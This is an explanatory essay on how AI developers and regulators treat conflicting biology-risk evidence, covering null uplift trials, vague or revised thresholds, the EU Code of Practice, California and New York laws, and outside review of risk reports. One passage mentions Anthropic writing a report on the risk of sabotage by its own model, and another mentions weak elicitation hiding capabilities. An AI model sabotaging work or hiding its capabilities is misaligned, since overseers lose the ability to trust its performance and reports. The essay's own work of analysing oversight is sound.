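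### Whether a null trial has ever lowered a rating

No developer appears to have publicly lowered a model's biology rating after a trial found no clear uplift. The obvious test case is the laboratory trial of novices, whose results came out in February 2026. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards for Opus 4 nine months earlier, and OpenAI had rated ChatGPT agent as High seven months earlier. In September 2026, both companies still treated their new models as dangerous in biology.

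They had good reasons, since the trial could not exclude a doubling of novices' success, used older models and did not include trained people.

The potential savings probably matter as well. Before a company builds its safeguards, a null result could save it months of engineering. Once the safeguards exist, removing them mainly saves running costs and spares legitimate users from blocked requests. A company can get many of those benefits without changing the rating by making the safeguards more precise, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

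This leaves the companies open to the criticism that trials can only raise a rating. If so, a developer whose safeguards are already in place has little reason to pay for one. A company could answer this criticism by stating in advance what result would lower a rating. It could, for instance, require a trial with biology graduates and a current model in which the upper end of the interval for uplift is below a doubling. None of the three frameworks contains such a rule.

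### The complaint that thresholds are vague

Chan and colleagues write that neither developers nor policymakers have set clear, consistently applied boundaries for the most worrying biology capabilities. The wording of the thresholds supports this claim, because two careful people could interpret "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" differently and reach opposite decisions from the same trial.

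In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely only on those assessments, it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic had the same difficulty with known biological weapons.

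The companies' best defence of vague thresholds is that precise tests go out of date quickly, and a vague threshold can still be used with new ones. If a developer had defined danger as outscoring virologists, its threshold would have been very clear, but models would have crossed it before anyone knew whether they helped novices.

That argument justifies changing the tests, but the companies could still define the uplift precisely. Amazon set a minimum gain of 10% of the scoring scale, a definition that doesn't depend on particular questions. Companies could similarly set a minimum uplift for each threat model, then choose new tasks as models improve.

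Even a precise uplift estimate would need a description of the study behind it. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing estimates from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work. Doubling the marks people get on a written plan is weaker evidence of danger than doubling the number who finish a laboratory procedure.

### The complaint that thresholds move

Critics also object that companies change their rules as their models come close to triggering them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 version replaced this commitment with narrower promises. For example, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor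 will soon have one.

Anthropic replies that the overall danger depends on every developer. If the careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument about what to do with a dangerous model, but it doesn't justify changing what counts as evidence that a model is dangerous. A company could release a model because competitors have similar ones and still state plainly that the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy requires something close to this, since the company must acknowledge significant risks even if its own contribution to them is small.

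Anthropic and OpenAI have both added checks on decisions that rely on competitors' behavior. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve any risk report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

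Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. One revision, made the month before the company released Mythos 5, changed the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The company had also tightened its standard for a notable result in its virus-planning trial, which made the trial less likely to produce one.

Some rule changes are reasonable corrections, as the stricter standard for virus protocols probably was. But an outsider can't easily tell a correction from a convenient adjustment, especially when the company has already seen results from similar models. Companies could reduce suspicion by reporting results under both the old and new rules for one further release, so that anyone could see whether the change affected the decision.

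Published rules have at least made some failures visible. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. That is probably true of the delay, but weak elicitation can cause a test to miss a dangerous capability, which is a more dangerous error than a false alarm.

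### What the European Union requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Its safety chapter covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A signatory that has dropped persuasion from its own framework must still assess manipulation under the Code.

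The Code lists question sets, computer tasks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and human uplift studies among the acceptable methods, but does not require any particular test. Developers must use methods that suit the model and the danger and meet high scientific standards. They must also put as much effort into getting good work out of the model as a realistic attacker would, and bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

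For each danger, developers define levels of risk in measurable terms and decide which levels are acceptable. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, in either numbers or words. They must also add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that weak elicitation made the model look less capable than it is. They should go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable.

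The safety margin is the closest thing in these laws and codes to a rule for conflicting results. Suppose a developer decides that doubling novices' success would be unacceptable, and a trial's interval runs from 0.7 to 2.4 times. The developer could not rely on the central estimate alone, because the margin has to account for the uncertainty. But the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or whether a strong proxy score should widen it, so two developers could follow the Code and make different decisions.

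### What American laws and promises add

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds, assess whether a model has crossed them, and use outside evaluators. Developers must follow their framework and publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state can fine a company for breaking its framework or for making misleading claims about catastrophic risk.

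The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. One way a model could contribute to a catastrophe is by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes information that people could find in a substantially similar form without an AI model.

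These two parts of the definition require different evidence. A proxy test seems able to detect expert-level help, but the exclusion for public information requires comparing that help with what people can find elsewhere. The results conflicted in Amazon's chemical scenario, where experts rated most of the instruction as expert-level but the trial did not find material uplift. SB 53 leaves the developer to decide which result matters more.

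New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar after amendments and takes effect in January 2027. It also relies on published frameworks and reports of serious incidents, which are due within 72 hours. Neither state requires an uplift trial or sets a level of uplift at which a developer must add safeguards.

Developers have responded by keeping their legal documents separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI (2026) published a framework for the California law and the EU Code, but still bases its internal practices on the *Preparedness Framework*, and some of those practices go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise handles legal definitions of catastrophe in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's voluntary framework concerns harm to thousands of people, while California's definition of catastrophe starts at more than 50.

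The separation also affects what regulators can enforce. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, for some risks, models the company uses only internally. If a promise appears only in the voluntary document, California may have a weaker basis for penalising a company that breaks it.

In September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House, including one on outside auditors. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its procedures may miss a bad judgement, because the company could run every required test and still misread a weak trial. Anthropic already has separate reviews for procedure and reasoning. An outside firm checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its procedures, while other reviewers may examine the reasoning in its risk reports. The new commitments will help with conflicting evidence only if auditors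 are also allowed to question a company's reasoning.

None of these laws or commitments specifies what a developer should do when a proxy test and an uplift trial disagree, so the developer decides. The EU Code requires developers to allow for uncertainty, the state laws require them to publish and follow their own methods, and the White House commitments add outside auditors.

### What an outside reviewer needs to see

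The STREAM reporting standard, published in 2025, lists what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. A report should explain how a test relates to the threat model, how the developer built and graded the test, which version of the model the developer tested, and how hard it tried to get the model's best performance. The report should also give human scores for comparison and explain how the results affected the decision. According to Gupta and colleagues, the standard's makers found that no model report met all its criteria.

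Its most useful requirement for conflicting results is that a developer explain what result would have changed its conclusion. If Anthropic stated what evidence would have put Mythos 5.1 above the threshold for novel weapons, a reviewer could check whether any test could have produced it. This check would have revealed the flaw in the Opus 4 trial, where even perfect plans could not have reached the company's upper level.

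For a proxy test, the reviewer needs the score calculated three ways, with refusals counted as right, counted as wrong and left out. For a trial, the number of successes in each group is more useful than a statement that the difference was not significant. With those numbers and the developer's margin, meaning the smallest uplift it considers material, the reviewer can calculate whether the trial ruled out material uplift. The reviewer also needs to know when the developer chose the margin and whether any control participants used AI.

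Some of this material could help an attacker, so a company can't publish all of it. Anthropic has a procedure for giving outside reviewers a nearly complete risk report. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their disagreements as long as they don't reveal confidential details. But Anthropic is required to use this procedure only in two cases, either when its oversight trust asks for it or when a report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

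The timing and division of the work can also limit a review. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days of sending the report, so they may arrive after the company has decided to proceed. Since July 2026, it has allowed different reviewers to read different sections. This lets specialists concentrate on what they know, but someone still has to see all the biology evidence together, because a reviewer who reads only the proxy tests or only the trials can't tell that they conflict.

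OpenAI leaves more to its own discretion. It seeks independent tests when it thinks a model warrants them and suitable evaluators are available, and its advisory group may ask for outside opinions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further by calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company ultimately wants full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

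A safety case could make conflicting results harder to ignore, because the developer has to connect each piece of evidence to a claim. A developer claiming that novices gain little from a model would have to account for both the high virology score and the width of the trial's interval. But because the developer writes the case, a reviewer also needs to see any results the developer left out. A public registry of planned uplift trials would help reviewers notice, for example, that a developer had started three trials and reported only one.
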